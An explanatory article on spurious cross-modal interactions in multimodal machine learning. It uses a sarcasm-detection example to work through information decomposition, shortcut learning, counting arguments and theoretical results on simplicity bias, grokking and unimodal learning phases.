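# Spurious cross-modal interactions: why multimodal models can fit their training labels and fail on unseen data

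## Cross-modal interactions and what makes one spurious

In multimodal machine learning, one model makes a single prediction from several kinds of data, called modalities. *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Liang, Zadeh and Morency, 2022) applies the term to any way of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon, including speech from a microphone, pictures from a camera, readings from a touch sensor and written language. The part of the model that combines the modalities is called the fusion. The simplest fusion adds up one score per modality. More elaborate forms, surveyed in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026), multiply features of different modalities together or use attention, which lets each element of one modality change how the model represents the elements of another.

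Many multimodal models are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a few categories. Developers train a classifier on examples labeled with the right answer, using a procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels. They keep back other examples from the same source, called held-out data, to check whether the fit extends to cases the model has not seen. Fitting the training labels proves little by itself because, as Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and developers have limited control over which one the procedure finds. Some of these functions rely on a spurious cross-modal interaction, which is a combination of modalities that goes with the label only in the training data.

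### An interaction in a two-by-two table

The usual example is sarcasm detection, in which a classifier receives short clips of people talking and decides whether the speaker is sarcastic. Suppose that sarcasm is simply a mismatch between the speaker's words and facial expression.

| | Smiling face | Frowning face |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words | sincere | sarcastic |
| Negative words | sarcastic | sincere |

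An additive model, whose output is a sum of one score per modality, cannot reproduce this table. Suppose the words contribute a score w₊ or w₋, the face contributes f₊ or f₋, and the model outputs "sarcastic" when the sum exceeds a threshold t. The sarcastic cells require w₊ + f₋ > t and w₋ + f₊ > t, which add up to w₊ + w₋ + f₊ + f₋ > 2t. The sincere cells require w₊ + f₊ ≤ t and w₋ + f₋ ≤ t, which make the same total at most 2t, so no choice of scores satisfies all four inequalities.

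The missing element is a cross-modal interaction, the part of a prediction that depends on a combination of modalities and cannot be written as a sum of one score per modality. Its order is the number of input variables that must be known together to determine its effect. The interaction in the table has order two. It would have order three if the verdict also depended on what had happened just before the speaker spoke.

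Now change the task to rating how cheerful a clip is, with one point for positive words and one for a smile.

| | Smiling face | Frowning face |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 2 | 1 |
| Negative words | 1 | 0 |

This table is additive because a smile adds one point whatever the words are. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) applies to images and sound a calculation from the classical design of experiments that measures the difference between the cheerfulness and sarcasm tables. The main effect of the words is the average change in the output when the words switch from negative to positive, and the main effect of the face is defined the same way. The interaction is half the difference between the sum of the two matching cells and the sum of the two mixed ones. For cheerfulness, both main effects are 1 and the interaction is ½(2 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 0. For sarcasm, with 1 for sarcastic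 and 0 for sincere, both main effects are 0 and the interaction is ½(0 − 1 − 1 + 0) = −1, so all the variation in the sarcasm table comes from the interaction.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, give the general definition. A model of a text t and an image v is additive if f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v), and interactive if no such split exists. They also made artificial data on which only an interaction helps. Each example consists of two random vectors that stand in for a text and an image, and the label depends on whether their product is positive or negative. An additive linear model reached 52.8 percent accuracy on held-out examples, where guessing would give 50 percent. A small neural network that could combine the inputs reached 99.0 percent. Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026), in *SynIB*, came closer to real sarcasm by using recordings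 of actors expressing six emotions. They replaced the sound of some clips with a voice expressing a contradictory emotion and labelled the result ironic.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The table describes a rule. A second way of describing the same situation measures information, in bits, where one bit settles an even yes-or-no question. Write X1 and X2 for the two modalities, Y for the label and I(X1,X2;Y) for everything the modalities together reveal about the label. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, brought to multimodal learning a decomposition of this quantity:

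I(X1,X2;Y) = redundancy + unique part of X1 + unique part of X2 + synergy

Redundancy is information that either modality provides on its own. Liang gives the example of someone who smiles while telling an obviously funny joke, where both the smile and the joke reveal good humour. Unique information is available from only one modality. For example, a thermometer and a blood-pressure cuff each give a doctor information that the other can't. Synergy is information about the label that is available only from the modalities together, and sarcasm is again the example.

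*Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives two more equations, for the information each modality carries about the label by itself. I(X1;Y) is the redundancy plus the unique part of X1, and I(X2;Y) is the redundancy plus the unique part of X2. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the decomposition needs one more definition, which Liang, Cheng and colleagues take from earlier work in information theory. They consider every joint distribution of the two modalities and the label that keeps the relation between each single modality and the label exactly as it is, and find the one in which the two modalities together carry the least information about the label. Synergy is the amount by which the information they carry in the real distribution exceeds that minimum.

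In the sarcasm table, with all four cells equally common, neither the words alone nor the face alone carries any information about the label, but together they determine it. The total information is 1 bit, all of it synergy.

Synergy is a property of the data, so it differs from a cross-modal interaction, which is a property of the function that a model computes. In a slightly different table, a clip is labelled "happy" only if the words are positive and the face smiles. Liang and colleagues give the exact values for this logical "and" as 0.31 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information. Yet an additive model can exploit this synergy and classify every clip correctly by giving one point for positive words and one for a smile, then applying a threshold of 1.5.

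Correlation between two modalities is different from interaction. People who say cheerful things usually smile, so words and faces are correlated in most collections of clips. Liang, Zadeh and Morency call this a connection, which exists in the data regardless of how the data are used, and reserve "interaction" for what arises when a model combines the modalities for a task. Either can occur without the other. In the cheerfulness table, the rating would still be a sum, with no interaction, even if words and face were perfectly correlated. When the cells of the sarcasm table are equally common, words and face are uncorrelated, but the label depends entirely on their interaction.

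Correlation between modalities makes it harder to tell what a model relies on. When a clip shows a cello and a cello is playing, a model can use the picture to answer a question about the sound, and its accuracy will not show that it did so. Ma and Lin therefore tested all four combinations of image and sound from pairs of clips. In the models they examined, changing the image affected answers about sound roughly as much as changing the sound did.

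### Combinations that hold and combinations that only fit

Suppose the sarcasm classifier trains on clips from a single television studio. Datasets in this field can be small. MUStARD, a standard collection that *MuVaC* (2026) uses, has 690 dialogues from television shows, half of them sarcastic. The classifier's developers hope it will learn to detect a mismatch between words and facial expression. If that mismatch also predicts sarcasm in clips outside the training set, it is a predictive interaction.

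Suppose eight of the training clips contain both the word "great" and a brick wall in the background, and all eight happen to be sarcastic. Across the training set, half of the clips with "great" are sarcastic, and so are half of those with a brick wall, so neither sign is useful alone. Because the eight shared clips are all sarcastic, the clips with only the word or only the wall must lean slightly towards sincerity. Adding the scores from those clips would therefore wrongly predict that the eight shared clips are sincere. Only the combination of word and wall fits the labels. If that combination has no real connection to sarcasm, it is a chance interaction, which exists in the training sample but not in the studio's output at large. For a single pair chosen in advance, the probability that all eight clips are sarcastic by chance is 1 in 256, but a model can draw on so many pairs that some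 will fit this well by chance.

The same eight clips could have come about in another way. Perhaps the wall is part of a bar set, and the writers have the barman answer every complaint with a sarcastic "great". Sincere scenes take place in the bar too, and sincere characters say "great" elsewhere. The combination of the wall and "great" is then a real regularity that will hold in this studio's new episodes. It is a source-specific interaction, because another studio has no such barman.

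The eight clips alone can't distinguish the accident from the barman's habit, but more data can. The accident disappears in held-out clips from the same studio, where about half of the new clips with "great" and a brick wall will be sarcastic. The barman's habit still holds there and fails only when the conditions change, for instance on clips from another studio. Such a difference between the conditions of training and use is usually called distribution shift.

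| Interaction | Training clips | Held-out clips, same studio | Clips from another studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive (mismatch of words and face) | fits | holds | holds |
| Chance ("great" and a wall, by accident) | fits | fails | fails |
| Source-specific ("great" and a wall, from the barman) | fits | holds | fails |

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules by the same two tests, regardless of modality. They call it overfitting when a rule fails on held-out data, a shortcut when it passes there but fails on systematically different data, and the intended solution when it passes both. In their demonstration, a small network had to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same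 layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the link between position and shape. As in the sarcasm table, neither vertical nor horizontal position predicts the shape alone, but the two together do. This interaction lies within one modality, but it went undetected on held-out data, as the barman's habit would.

Held-out data reveal a chance interaction only if enough of the examples contain the combination. Eight clips in 690 are 1.2 percent, so a held-out set of 69 clips would contain fewer than one such clip on average, and a mistake on it would barely change overall accuracy. Kontras and colleagues found this problem in artificial data where only a few examples required both modalities. The model fitted those few perfectly in training, but its accuracy on new examples that required both modalities was 50.1 percent, no better than chance. Its overall test accuracy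 was still 94.4 percent, so that figure alone would not have revealed the failure.

A test under changed conditions can expose a spurious interaction only if the change affects that interaction. *MuVaC* reports results on MUStARD with two splits of the data, one with the same speakers in training and testing and one with no speakers in common. The second split would expose an interaction tied to a particular speaker, such as the barman, but not one that comes from a habit shared by all writers of television comedy.

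### Shortcuts that need only one modality

A model can also go wrong without any interaction. If most clips with the word "obviously" are sarcastic, a classifier can score well using the transcript and ignoring the face. A rule that uses only one modality and gives right answers in training without doing the intended task is called a unimodal shortcut. In visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about a picture, a well-known example is answering "blue" to any question about the colour of the sky. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) observed that research on shortcuts had concentrated on unimodal ones, and distinguished these from multimodal shortcuts, which involve the question and the image together. *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (2023) likewise separates biases in one modality from those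 that arise from cross-modal interactions, and notes that existing remedies dealt with the unimodal ones.

The tests in the table above do not distinguish a unimodal shortcut from a source-specific interaction. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined reward models, which score other models' answers by how well people would like them, and found text-only rules that succeeded on data from the same source and failed on data from others. This is the pattern in the barman example, but without an image. Removing a modality distinguishes the two, because a text-only shortcut still works without the image and an interaction does not.

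Even then, one score is not enough. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 clips, many of them sarcastic, in which the words suggest the opposite of the speaker's true feeling. Models without special training for the task answered at most 32.7 percent correctly. Adding the transcript to a silent video lowered the accuracy of three models by 46 to 53 percentage points, which is strong evidence that they relied on the words. But a high score would not have been evidence that they didn't. When the researchers inverted every answer from a text-only model, 94.4 percent were correct. On 280 other clips, whose words match the speaker's feeling, only 0.7 percent of the inverted answers were correct, so both scores are needed to detect the inversion.

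### Spurious relative to what

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, gives the two usual origins as coincidence and an outside variable that affects both sides, which correspond roughly to the accident and the barman. But a correlation can be dependable without being causal. In an example from Bell and Wang, bright nights are correlated with large tides because both depend on the phase of the moon. Making the night brighter would not change the tides, yet a model that predicts tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

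Machine learning researchers rarely use the causal sense. Of 287 papers that Bell and Wang classified, only 4 percent appealed to causation, while 44 percent treated a correlation as spurious because it fails to generalise and 36 percent because it is irrelevant to the task. Bell and Wang also note that researchers who use the generalisation criterion seldom specify the data to which a rule should generalise. No rule can hold under all conceivable conditions, so without such a limit every correlation would count as spurious.

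The definition of a spurious interaction therefore has to include the conditions of use. If the classifier will only ever sort the archive of the studio it trained on, the barman's "great" is a predictive interaction and there is no reason to remove it. If a broadcaster applies the model to programmes from everywhere, the same rule is spurious. A mismatch between words and face can also fail as a sign of sarcasm. In one clip from Wang and colleagues, a child announces with a beaming smile that grandpa has come to scold their father, and nobody is being sarcastic. A chance interaction is spurious wherever the model is used, because it fails even in the conditions it came from.

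*MM-SPUBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for language models that also accept images, draws the line elsewhere. It divides each input into core features, which are essential to the right answer, spurious features, which are not, and noise. A spurious attribute z is one that image and text share and the right answer c lacks. The multimodal spurious correlation is then

p(z | x_core, y_core, c) ≫ p(z | x_core, y_core)

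where x_core and y_core are the core features of image and text: given these features, z is much more likely once the answer is known as well. A model has multimodal spurious bias if it tends to use this correlation in its responses. In the benchmark's example a boot stands among the toiletries in a bathroom, and the model, asked what the object is, answers "a container for liquids".

This definition starts from relevance, since someone has to decide beforehand which features are essential. Taken strictly, it also requires the core features to leave the answer partly open. If they determined c completely, knowing c would add nothing and the two sides of the inequality would be equal. The larger difference is in what counts as "multimodal". *MM-SPUBENCH* derives the inequality from a strong correlation in the images alone, a weak one in the text and a weak link between the two. A model that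 associates bathrooms with bottles, whatever the question, can satisfy it, although this fault is a unimodal shortcut and involves no interaction. *SAGE* (2025), which studies models that match pictures to captions, includes a change of conditions in its definition. The spurious feature, such as a land background behind land birds, is almost certain to appear in training and much less likely to appear in the test data. The *MM-SPUBENCH* definition has no such clause, but its test also changes the conditions, using pictures and questions chosen to weaken the correlations in the training data. Such tests are suited to source-specific faults. A model that had fitted the accidental brick wall would fail them too, but only a comparison with held-out clips from its own studio would show that the wall didn't predict the label there either.

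## Theory: how many rules fit the same labels, and which one training finds

Chance interactions such as the accidental brick wall arise because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of inputs. Any classifier that can use combinations, whether or not it is a neural network, soon has far more of them available than it has training examples.

### Labelling a ten-by-ten table

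Suppose a classifier distinguishes ten kinds of text and ten kinds of image, which makes 100 pairs. If each pair is either sarcastic or sincere, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) ways to label them all.

An additive model can produce very few of these. In the two-by-two table of words and faces, a threshold on the sum of two scores produces 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions are the sarcasm table and its reverse, in which a mismatch means sincerity. For larger tables, a formula by the information theorist Thomas Cover gives an upper limit. It counts the ways in which a flat boundary through the origin can divide n points in D dimensions into two labelled groups:

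2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, D−1)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each text-image pair is one point, so n is 100. The model has ten text scores and ten image scores. The threshold adds no freedom, because subtracting it from every text score and comparing the sums with zero gives the same labels. One of the twenty scores is redundant, since raising every text score by one and lowering every image score by one leaves all the sums unchanged. D is therefore 19, and the formula gives about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ labellings, or roughly one in 20 billion of all possible labellings. The true number for this table is smaller, about 8.8 × 10¹⁵, because Cover's formula is exact only for points in general position, and these 100 points form a regular grid.

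Suppose the training data contain 40 of the 100 pairs. Each known label halves the number of labellings that fit, which leaves 2⁶⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. For each of the other 60 pairs, the label is "sarcastic" in exactly half of the remaining labellings and "sincere" in the other half. A method that favours none of these labellings could only guess the labels of the other 60 pairs, and more clips of the same 40 pairs would not help.

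For an additive model, known labels do constrain unknown ones. If the training clips never show negative words with a frown, the two-by-two table has three known labels, which are sincere for positive words with a smile and sarcastic for the two mixed cases. When the words are positive, replacing the smile with a frown raises the total from below the threshold to above it. The same replacement must raise the total by the same amount when the words are negative. The total for negative words with a smile is already above the threshold, so an additive model has to label the missing cell sarcastic. The correct label is sincere, so restricting the form of the rule allows a model to generalise but doesn't ensure that it generalises correctly.

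### Coin-flip labels

Pairs that do appear in training, but only rarely, can fit the labels by accident. Suppose a coin toss decides the label of every training clip, so that there is nothing to learn, and consider a feature that is present in eight clips. The probability that all eight have the same label is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1/128. (For the brick wall it was 1/256, because there only "all sarcastic" counted.)

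With 1,000 words and 1,000 image features, there are 2,000 single features and one million cross-modal pairs. If each feature and each pair appears in eight clips, about 16 single features and 7,800 pairs will match one label perfectly by chance. On new clips, a rule based on any of them will be right half the time. The number of perfect matches depends heavily on how many clips contain each feature or pair.

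| Clips containing it | Probability that all labels agree | Expected accidental rules, 2,000 single features | Expected accidental rules, 1,000,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/16 | 125 | 62,500 |
| 8 | 1/128 | 16 | 7,800 |
| 12 | 1/2,048 | 1 | 490 |
| 21 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.002 | 1 |

These averages hold even though real pairs overlap, but overlap makes the totals vary more from one dataset to the next.

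The table also shows a limit to the argument. With 500 times as many candidates, the number of clips needed to bring the expected number of accidents down to one rises only from 12 to 21. An interaction that holds without exception in 50 clips is almost certainly not an accident. In practice, however, a pair appears in fewer clips than either of its parts. In a collection of 690 clips, the size of MUStARD, a word and an image feature that each appear in a tenth of the clips will each appear in 69. If they occur independently, they appear together in about seven. The probability that the word always appears with the same label by accident is about 1 in 3 × 10²⁰, while for the pair it is 1 in 64.

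Interactions of higher order are more numerous again. As Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, point out, N variables contain C(N, k) possible interactions of order k. They use the count to explain dropout, a training technique that randomly blanks out parts of a network's input or interior. Their example has 25 variables. If 12 of those came from text and 13 from an image, most of the larger groups would be cross-modal:

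| Order | Possible groups of variables | Groups that include both text and image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 156 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 1,794 |
| 4 | 12,650 | 11,440 |

Each group can also support many rules. Four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations of values, and the training examples have to be spread over all of them.

### Networks that can fit random labels

Large neural networks seem to contradict this reasoning. In *Understanding deep learning (still) requires rethinking generalization* (2021), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues pointed out that networks that classify new pictures well can also fit a training set with random labels. Such a network could learn an enormous number of bad rules, yet when the labels are correct it usually learns a good one.

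This is a sound objection to the idea that a large space of rules must lead to failure. The counting argument still holds, because bad rules can also fit the correct labels. For example, a rule that agrees with the good rule on the training pictures and reverses its answer on every other picture fits the labels equally well. The network could represent many such rules, but training does not arrive at them, so the explanation must lie in the network and the training procedure. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data.

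Whether a multimodal model relies on spurious interactions therefore depends on its inductive bias. Theorists have proved what that bias is for some simplified networks, but no theorem discussed here covers a realistic multimodal model. The results on low-order rules and XOR clusters concern interactions in general and do not divide the inputs into modalities. The theory of the unimodal phase covers multimodal networks, but only those whose output is additive.

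### The preference for low-order rules

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies what networks do with combinations that never occur in training. Each input is either +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, which corresponds to the order of an interaction. Let x₁ be +1 for positive words and −1 for negative ones, and let x₂ be +1 for a smile and −1 for a frown. If +1 also stands for "sincere", the sarcasm table is the product x₁x₂, which has degree two.

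The network trains on every input outside an "unseen" region and fits all the training labels, but many other functions also fit them. Abbe and colleagues define the min-degree interpolator as the fitting function with the least weight on products of the highest degree, then on those of the next highest, and so on down. There is always exactly one such function.

One of their test cases is the sarcasm table with the last cell missing. On the three remaining cells, x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 have the same values: 1, −1 and −1. In the missing cell, where both inputs are −1, x₁x₂ is +1 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 is −3. The researchers added 13 irrelevant inputs and trained a Transformer, the attention-based architecture behind current language models. It learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. Like the additive model above, it would classify negative words with a frown as sarcastic, with a score far from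 the threshold.

Abbe and colleagues proved that this happens in the random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights while training adjusts only the second. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The true function depends on a fixed number of inputs, while the total number of inputs, d, grows without limit.
- The number of random features also grows without limit.
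- The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted input, can express products of every degree involved.

Under these assumptions, gradient descent starting from zero weights approaches the min-degree interpolator. Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. It favors low-degree functions here because high-degree products require larger weights in this model. The sum of the squared weights needed to represent a product of k inputs grows at least in proportion to dᵏ. With 100 inputs, a pairwise product therefore needs a sum on the order of 100 times as large as a single input does. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution that fits the labels with the smallest weights, so it avoids high-degree products.

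The preference for single inputs over pairs depends on the activation function. It is weaker for ReLU, a common choice that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. It disappears for an activation that squares its input.

Abbe and colleagues also proved two theorems about linear networks, but these are less relevant to interactions. They cover linear functions when one input never varies in training, so the only question is whether the network uses that input or a constant. When trained from small initial weights, it uses the constant. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that min-degree interpolators similarly ignore every input that stayed fixed in training, so they must fail whenever the true rule depends on one of those inputs.

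In experiments, the strength of the preference varied with the network's design. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary networks of fully connected layers, also gave some weight to the higher-degree product. So did a Transformer without position labels in which each position could attend only to earlier ones. When the true function was x₀x₁ and the first input was always +1 in training, this Transformer learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁. When the two inputs were the last ones in the sequence, the weight on the product fell to 0.06. The preference also weakened or disappeared when nearly all the inputs were relevant.

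A preference for low order would protect a model from some spurious interactions but make it more prone to unimodal shortcuts. Suppose a studio adds canned laughter exactly when words and face disagree. The mismatch is an interaction of order two, while the laughter is a single input, so a learner with this preference would rely on the laughter and fail on programmes without it. Abbe and colleagues tested a function with the same structure. The true rule consisted of three pairwise products, each of which equalled a single input throughout training. The Transformer learned the three single inputs and almost nothing of the products.

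Their setting leaves out chance interactions because the labels contain no errors and training covers the whole seen region.

### Training time and noisy inputs

An interaction of three or more inputs is easier to learn when part of it is useful on its own. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (Abbe, Boix Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures this with a quantity called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to discover at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of one, because each term adds one input to those already found, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of three. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training time for d inputs grows roughly as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is smaller than two. With 100 inputs, a leap of three would then take about 100 times as long as a leap of two. They proved a version of the conjecture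 for certain functions and two-layer networks, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution. By this measure, a cross-modal interaction of three inputs takes longer to find when none of its parts is useful on its own than when it accompanies a useful signal in one modality. For a pair, as in the sarcasm table, the conjecture gives roughly d² with or without such a signal.

Errors in the inputs also weaken interactions more than they weaken single features. Suppose software misjudges the tone of the words in 10 percent of clips and, independently, the facial expression in 10 percent. Each judgement is right in 90 percent of clips. A judgement of whether the two match is right when both individual judgements are right or both are wrong, which happens in 82 percent of clips (0.81 + 0.01). A product of three such inputs is right in about 76 percent.

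In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on inputs with random errors of this kind and tested them on clean inputs. The Transformers did well when the true rule was a product of a few inputs, since that product is also the best predictor on noisy data. They typically failed when the true rule was a randomly chosen function of a few inputs. The best predictor on noisy data is then often simpler than the true rule, and the Transformers learned the simpler one. Their accuracy on held-out data with the same errors was close to the best possible, so ordinary validation would not have shown the problem. LSTMs, an older type of network with a weaker bias toward simple rules, also failed, so weakening that bias was not enough by itself to fix the problem.

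### When a more complex rule is worth its cost

The amount of data also affects which rule training finds. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as the search for the shortest message from which someone else could reconstruct the training labels. The message describes a rule and lists corrections for the labels the rule gets wrong. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so it is worth choosing only if it shortens the list of corrections by more than it lengthens the description.

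In the coin-flip example, each random label takes one bit without a rule. Identifying one pair among a million takes about 20 bits, and saying which label it predicts takes one more. A pair that fits eight clips by accident saves only eight bits, so the shortest message uses none of the 7,800 accidental pairs. The barman's "great" in front of a brick wall, if it occurs in 50 clips, saves about 50 bits, well over the 21 needed to describe it. A learner that compressed perfectly would therefore reject most chance interactions and accept source-specific ones.

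The same reasoning predicts when a learner stops using a simple shortcut. Suppose a single word gives the right label in 90 percent of clips, and a cross-modal pair of features gives it in all of them. Correcting the word's errors takes about 0.47 bits per clip. Identifying the pair takes about nine bits more than identifying one of 2,000 single features, so the pair gives the shorter total description after about 20 clips. Real interactions usually take far more than nine extra bits to describe, so the learner needs more clips before it switches. Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on partly artificial data and found that neural networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

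More data can also have the opposite effect, because a network has to find the better rule before it can use it. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks on parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of the relevant inputs are switched on, and the network has to discover which half of the inputs are relevant. With a fixed number of training steps, adding distinct examples could slow a Transformer's learning so much that its final accuracy fell. Its training accuracy was also low, which shows that it had not yet found the rule, rather than found one that failed to generalise. The effect shrank but did not vanish when the number of steps grew with the data.

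Paren also compared Transformers with MLPs and found that the Transformers were better at learning from noisy features, while the MLPs were better at learning complex ones when given enough data. The difference can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used different learning rates and safeguards against overfitting.

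### Memorising first and generalising later: XOR clusters

The theorem in Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, does allow for wrong training labels. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the pattern in the sarcasm table, where the answer depends on whether two things differ. The data form four clusters in a space of p dimensions. The clusters centred on μ₁ and −μ₁ belong to one class, and those centred on μ₂ and −μ₂ belong to the other. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and equally long. Each data point is a cluster centre plus random noise, and a small constant fraction of the n training labels are flipped.

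The theorem by Xu and colleagues covers a multimodal case, although they do not mention modalities. Let the first half of the dimensions describe the words and the second half the face, and let a and b be vectors of equal length for positive words and a smile. Then μ₁ = (a, b) and −μ₁ = (−a, −b) are the matching cells of the sarcasm table, and μ₂ = (a, −b) and −μ₂ = (−a, b) are the mismatches.

The network has two layers with ReLU activation, and gradient descent adjusts only the first. With high probability, training then goes through these stages:

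- After a single step, the network classifies every training example according to its given label, including the flipped ones. On new examples its error rate is close to one half.
- After a number of steps proportional to n^0.01, its error on new examples is almost zero. It still reproduces every flipped training label.
- The guarantee ends after √n steps. The theorem says nothing about what happens with longer training.

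Some models fit their training labels perfectly but generalise to new data only later, which is called grokking. A model can also fit wrong labels without making its predictions on new data worse, which is called benign overfitting.

The proof explains both stages. In a space with so many dimensions, the noise in each training example is nearly perpendicular to the noise in every other. After one step, the network behaves approximately like a linear classifier built from the sum of all training examples, each multiplied by its label. This classifier fits each training label using that example's noise, which carries no information about new examples, and no linear classifier can separate the XOR clusters. Over the following steps, the units that push the output towards one class align with μ₁ or −μ₁, the units that push it towards the other align with μ₂ or −μ₂, and these directions come to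 dominate the output for new examples.

A linear classifier is additive because it sums one score from the words and one from the face. In the multimodal case, the additive rule is therefore the one that memorises chance patterns in the training data, while the cross-modal interaction generalises. Additive models were heavily restricted in the ten-by-ten table because they had only 19 free numbers, but an additive model with more input dimensions than training examples can fit random labels too.

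The theorem relies on extreme assumptions. It requires ‖μ‖² ≥ C·n^0.51·√p and p ≥ C·n²·‖μ‖², where ‖μ‖ is the length of the cluster centres and C is a large constant. Together, these imply that p is at least n^5.02 even if C were only 1, so 100 training examples would need more than ten billion input dimensions. The initial weights must also be very small relative to the size of a training step. Delayed generalisation can occur without such extreme values, as *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) reports it in an ordinary training run on similar data. The paper also proves that starting from the input representation of a smaller, weaker network can remove the delay.

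Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that the delay also occurs in ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, so it is not specific to interactions. They also proved that the choice of training settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have so far failed, so developers should not expect longer training alone to replace a spurious rule.

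### The unimodal phase

A multimodal network often learns to use one modality long before the other. Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how long this unimodal phase lasts in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. Their networks start from small random weights and minimise squared error. Each modality has its own layers up to the fusion layer, and the two share the layers after it.

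A network that fuses the modalities in its first layer learns both at almost the same time. If fusion happens later, training passes near a saddle point, a configuration of weights where progress almost stops although better solutions exist. At this saddle, the network makes the best prediction it can from modality A alone, and it escapes only after a delay.

For a two-layer network with late fusion and a single number per modality, the result takes a simple form. Let t_A and t_B be the times at which the network learns each modality, with A first. Write c_A and c_B for the covariance of each modality with the label, c_AB for the covariance between the modalities, and v_A for the variance of A. Then

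t_B / t_A = 1 + (|c_A| − |c_B|) / |c_B − c_A·c_AB / v_A|

Suppose the label is the sum of the two inputs and A has twice the standard deviation of B. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the network takes four times as long to learn B as to learn A. The ratio rises to 5 at a correlation of 0.5 and to about 17 at 0.9. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, the network never learns B.

Correlation also distorts the weights during the unimodal phase, because the weight on A also accounts for some of what B contributes. In this example, at a correlation of 0.5, the weight on A rises to 1.25 before falling to its correct value of 1.

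The modality a network learns first may not be the more useful one. For example, suppose inputs A and B are uncorrelated, A has twice the standard deviation of B, and the label is 0.4 times A plus B. If B has a variance of 1, the covariance with the label is 1.6 for A and 1 for B, so the network learns A first, even though B accounts for 61 percent of the variance in the label. Zhang and colleagues call this superficial modality preference. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to models that combine several sensors and warns that they can overfit the sensor they learn fastest.

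The unimodal phase can do lasting harm when training data is scarce, but not when it is plentiful, because the network then eventually learns both modalities. Zhang and colleagues gave each modality 50 dimensions and trained on either 700 or 70 examples. With 70, the late-fusion network was already overfitting the first modality before it had learned the second. Stopping training at the lowest error on new data left a network that used only the first modality, while training longer left the overfitting in place.

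They also tested how the position of the fusion layer affects ReLU networks trained to recognise a handwritten digit from two images, one of which might be corrupted. A five-layer network took 1.3 times as long to learn the second modality as the first when fusion came in the first layer, and 6.4 times as long when it came in the last.

The main theory explains unimodal shortcuts better than spurious interactions. A linear network's output is a sum of one score per modality, so it contains no cross-modal interaction at any stage of training. The same is true of a ReLU network with fusion in the last layer, because each modality has its own branch and the network only adds their outputs. Neither network can learn the sarcasm table. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier fusion helps networks learn synergy, while later fusion helps them learn features within one modality. They support the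 claim about later fusion with a task that includes an XOR within one modality, which two-layer late-fusion networks always learned and early-fusion networks sometimes failed to learn.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham have since extended the same mechanism to networks that can represent interactions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) shows that a solution available to a small network reappears as a resting point, often a saddle, in any larger network of the same type. Training from small initial weights can move from one such saddle to the next, adding one or a few units each time. A unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that scans an image) or an attention head. The paper's analysis of this movement covers two-layer networks, and it does not apply to large random initial weights or to every activation function.

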